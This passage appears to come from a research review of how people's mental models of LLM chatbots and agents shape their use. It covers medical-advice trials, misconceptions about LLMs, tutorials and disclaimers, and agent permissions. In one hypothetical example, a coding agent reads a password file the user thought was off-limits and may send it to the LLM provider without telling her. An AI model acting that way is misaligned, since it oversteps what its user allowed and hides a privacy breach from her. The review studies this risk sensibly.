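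### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Doctors can at least compare a chatbot's answer with their medical training, but most patients can't. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. Participants imagined facing one or two of the scenarios at home, decided what to do, and named the conditions they had considered.

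The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Separately, the researchers gave the LLMs the full text of each scenario.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, given the full text | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
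| Named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right action, given the full text | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using any of the three LLMs named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were significantly higher, at 1.76 times those of the LLM users. The four groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, and only 43% of their choices were right.

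The LLMs identified relevant conditions less often in conversation than when they were given the full text, partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person added more symptoms later.

People also failed to make good use of what the LLMs told them. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Listing fewer conditions also gave them fewer chances to include a relevant one.

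The LLMs' inconsistent answers made matters worse. Two people sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The trial did not test what participants believed about LLMs, but some of their behaviour suggests poor mental models. Several asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the LLM little opportunity to suggest other causes. Two seem to have assumed that a confident-sounding answer was correct. Someone who understood that the LLM had only the information she typed would have more reason to describe every symptom. But participants were reading about an invented patient, and people with real symptoms might take more care or, if frightened, less.

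All three LLMs are older than those people use now. More medical knowledge would probably add little, since these models already named a relevant condition in at least 90% of cases when they had the full text. Newer models could help more by asking about missing symptoms, though *MentalHospital* (2026) suggests that LLMs still needed to improve at interviewing. In its simulated psychiatric consultations, human experts scored 4.25 for the professionalism of their interviewing and the best of 12 LLMs scored 3.72, although the best LLMs expressed empathy better than the experts. But Bean and colleagues found that LLMs playing patients got better results than their human participants and predicted those participants' results only weakly, so we would need a new trial with real people to know how the public does with current chatbots.

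Changing how people work with an LLM may also help. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes two trials in which physicians diagnosed the same written cases. In the first, access to GPT-4 raised their scores by a statistically insignificant two percentage points, although GPT-4 alone beat the control group by 16 points. In the second, the physician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Physicians' accuracy was 82% to 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. This approach ensures that the AI gets the full case, which Bean's participants often failed to provide.

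### Does it help to know how an LLM works?

The main argument in Lin's paper is that six common ideas lead people to reason badly about LLMs. Each is partly true but leaves out something important.

| The idea | What is true | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM is just autocomplete | It learns by predicting the next piece of text | Further training and tools change what the finished system can do |
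| It gives the average of the internet | It learns patterns from a huge amount of text | Prompts and settings affect which patterns appear |
| It only repeats its training data | It can reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Its internal numbers stay fixed during use | The product around it may store chats and use them again |
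| Its safety training is a removable filter | Some products do add separate filters | Safety training changes the same numbers that hold its knowledge |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | It can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Skill at a task is not evidence of beliefs or wishes |

Lin traces these errors to four distinctions that people overlook: between how a model was trained and the product built on it, between everything a model could write and one particular answer, among three kinds of memory, and between doing a task well and having aims of one's own. The first distinction matters when a product adds a search tool. In one test that Lin cites, GPT-4 answered factual questions 32.6% to 49% more accurately when it could look up information, so a person who learned what GPT-4 knows without search would misjudge it in a product that has search.

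Lin did not measure how many people hold each idea, or whether correcting it improves their decisions. Some corrections seem much more useful than others. For example, a doctor who learns that a product stores her chats could change what she types into it, but learning that safety training is not a filter probably wouldn't change how she uses it.

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether a structural model helps people catch an LLM's mistakes. They had 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants write a job application letter in 20 minutes. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5, offered up to five ways to continue the text whenever the writer pressed a key. Writers could also type instructions to steer it. The researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

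Half the participants, chosen at random, first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The rest watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the LLM generated suggestions and how the writer's text and instructions affected those suggestions. This group then scored better on questions about the assistant's inner workings.

It did not make them better at catching mistakes. Their letters needed about two-thirds of a standard deviation more corrections per word, according to the grammar checker Grammarly. They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, how many they accepted or how much they edited them. Researchers who rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone found no significant difference either.

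Rismani and colleagues cautiously suggest that understanding the assistant made people trust it too much. The group with the longer video rated the assistant easier to use, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of ratings compared.

The explanation may not have done any harm. In a pilot with eight people, the result was the opposite. People who had seen the longer video accepted suggestions that contained mistakes 11% of the time, compared with 22% for the others. In the main study, 16 of the 24 people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the long one. Rismani and colleagues found no significant effect of native language on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but a sample this small could easily miss one.

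The experiment is better evidence that this kind of explanation doesn't help people catch errors. The longer video covered how the LLM produced its suggestions, but the mistakes came from an extra step the researchers had added. Knowing how the rest of the system worked didn't help people tell which suggestions were faulty. They could have caught the mistakes just by reading carefully. The music lesson that Kulesza and colleagues tested was more useful because it covered what users could do.

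### What users of an agent also need to know

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent may have already changed a file or sent a message by the time the user sees a result. Users therefore need to know what an agent can access, what it is allowed to do there, what information it keeps, and when it will stop to ask them.

In the earlier example from Sanchez and colleagues, a programmer keeps the password to a customer database in a file on her computer. She lists the file in .gitignore so that the version-control program Git won't include it when she publishes her code. When she asks a coding agent to find out why her program can't connect to the database, she mistakenly assumes the agent can't read the file because it is on the list.

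But the list doesn't lock the file, and another program running under her account can usually open it. Some agents may skip listed files by default, but others may not. If hers reads the file, it may send the password to the company that runs the LLM. The agent fixes the connection and the code works, but nothing in the result shows her what happened. She understood Git correctly but applied that knowledge to a different tool, much as Norman's calculator users did.

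She could test her belief by listing a file that contains a made-up password and asking the agent to quote the password. If the agent quotes it, her belief is wrong. If it doesn't, she has learned less, because the agent might still open the file another way during a longer task.

The agent's developers could instead make her belief true by blocking access to listed files unless she gives permission. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) offers some support for fitting a system to its users. It found that people had conflicting mental models of a system that answers questions in conversation, and that adapting the system to those models made conversations more efficient and successful. But because people's models conflict, no single default will suit everyone.

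An assistant's access to data is separate from its permission to act on that data. An assistant that can read a doctor's email to summarize it may or may not be able to send or delete messages. A doctor who thinks the assistant only reads email could approve a broad request for access without realizing that this also lets the assistant send messages.

Memory is harder to understand because it has several parts. Lin distinguishes what the LLM learned in training, what is in the current conversation, and what the product stores elsewhere, such as logs, user profiles and documents. A user who deletes a conversation may wrongly think the product has kept nothing from it. She may also wrongly expect an agent to remember everything she has told it. If she tells it at the start of a long job never to touch the billing folder, the instruction may drop out of the limited amount of text the LLM can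 take in at once, unless the product saves it and supplies it again.

People have different ideas of how chatbots and the wider systems around them work. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) identified four mental models in interviews with 21 people about products such as Gemini and ChatGPT. These differences matter because people use their mental models to make decisions that affect their privacy.

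A user also needs to know when the agent will ask for approval. If she expects a question before every risky step, she will take silence to mean that nothing risky has happened. Asking more often won't necessarily help, since someone who approves 30 harmless requests in an hour may not read the next one.

Products that combine several agents add further difficulties. The 13 Microsoft developers interviewed for *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* thought of them as teams whose members had roles such as assistant or reviewer. They described errors that passed from one agent to the next and agents that got stuck in unproductive loops. Even rare errors add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps is right 98% of the time and no later step catches a mistake, the whole job will be right only about 67% of the time. Thinking of the agents as a team may also make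 the reviewer's check seem more independent than it is. If the reviewer runs on the same LLM as the agent it checks, it may well miss the same things.

Research on what users know about agents is at an early stage. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) describes a study by Brachman and colleagues, *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025), of what people know and want to know about a chatbot that can act as an agent. The study's 24 participants came from a large international technology company, so they probably knew more about software than most users. Petridis and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, studied the mental models people use when they brief humans and AI on long tasks. Sanchez and colleagues class both studies as relying on interviews or open questions. These methods are good for finding out what people think an agent needs to be told, but they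 can't show whether people's briefings work.

The two images in Petridis and colleagues' title suggest that a user can either give an agent a direction and leave the route open, or specify every step. A human colleague given only a direction can fill the gaps from shared experience and will probably ask before doing anything drastic, but an agent may do neither. If the user specifies every step, however, she does much of the work herself, and her plan may fail as soon as something unexpected happens. A reasonable compromise is to state the goal, what the agent must not touch, and when it must stop and ask. An experiment could compare these approaches by how often the agent finishes the job and how often it does something the user didn't want.

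### Tutorials, disclaimers and reminders

A one-time tutorial can teach people facts about a system and how to control it, as the music lesson did. There is less evidence that a general lesson about LLMs helps people reject bad answers. The longer video about the writing assistant did not help people do this. Short videos that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions changed reliance very little, and wrong advice still lowered the scores of doctors who had taken a 20-hour course.

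Tutorials therefore seem better suited to teaching users about agents' permissions than about chatbots' errors. A programmer can learn once that listing a file in .gitignore doesn't stop her agent from accessing it, and knowing this will be useful until the product changes. Because products change often, Rismani and colleagues argue for continually correcting users' mental models, for example with brief explanations attached to particular outputs. Most of Hoefer's participants did not experiment unprompted, so he suggests a safe practice area with examples that show the system's limits. Neither study tested its proposal.

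Many chatbots display a general disclaimer that they can make mistakes. This can lower people's confidence, but it doesn't show them which answers to doubt. Suppose a user is 85% sure of each of ten answers, of which six are right. If a disclaimer makes her 60% sure of each, her confidence matches the chatbot's accuracy, but she still doesn't know which four are wrong. The disclaimer would help only if it led her to check all ten, or at least those where a mistake would matter most. A warning may also fail to reduce a chatbot's influence, as happened with the labels on the chatbot that takes its user's side.

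A reminder that varies with the answer can help more. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the LLMs begin their explanations by saying that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". People were more confident in answers when the LLM expressed more confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the LLM's own probabilities, to simulate a chatbot that always reported its confidence accurately. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the LLM's real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

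Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to correct the LLM. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected the LLM's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the LLM's was right 39% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions of AI failures had the same limit. Outside an experiment, someone who reads "I am not sure" can look the answer up or ask an expert, so honest wording may be more useful in practice than this result suggests.

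It will also sometimes mislead by attaching "I am sure" to a wrong answer, because the LLMs' probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 75% to 78% of the time.

A reminder from an agent could be more specific, because the software can record which file the agent is about to open and where the contents will go. A company could test such reminders with programmers who use a coding agent on a project containing fake passwords. Some would get a tutorial on what the agent can read, some would get a message just before it opened a listed file, some would get both, and some would get neither. The company could count how many fake passwords left the computer and how many harmless requests people refused.
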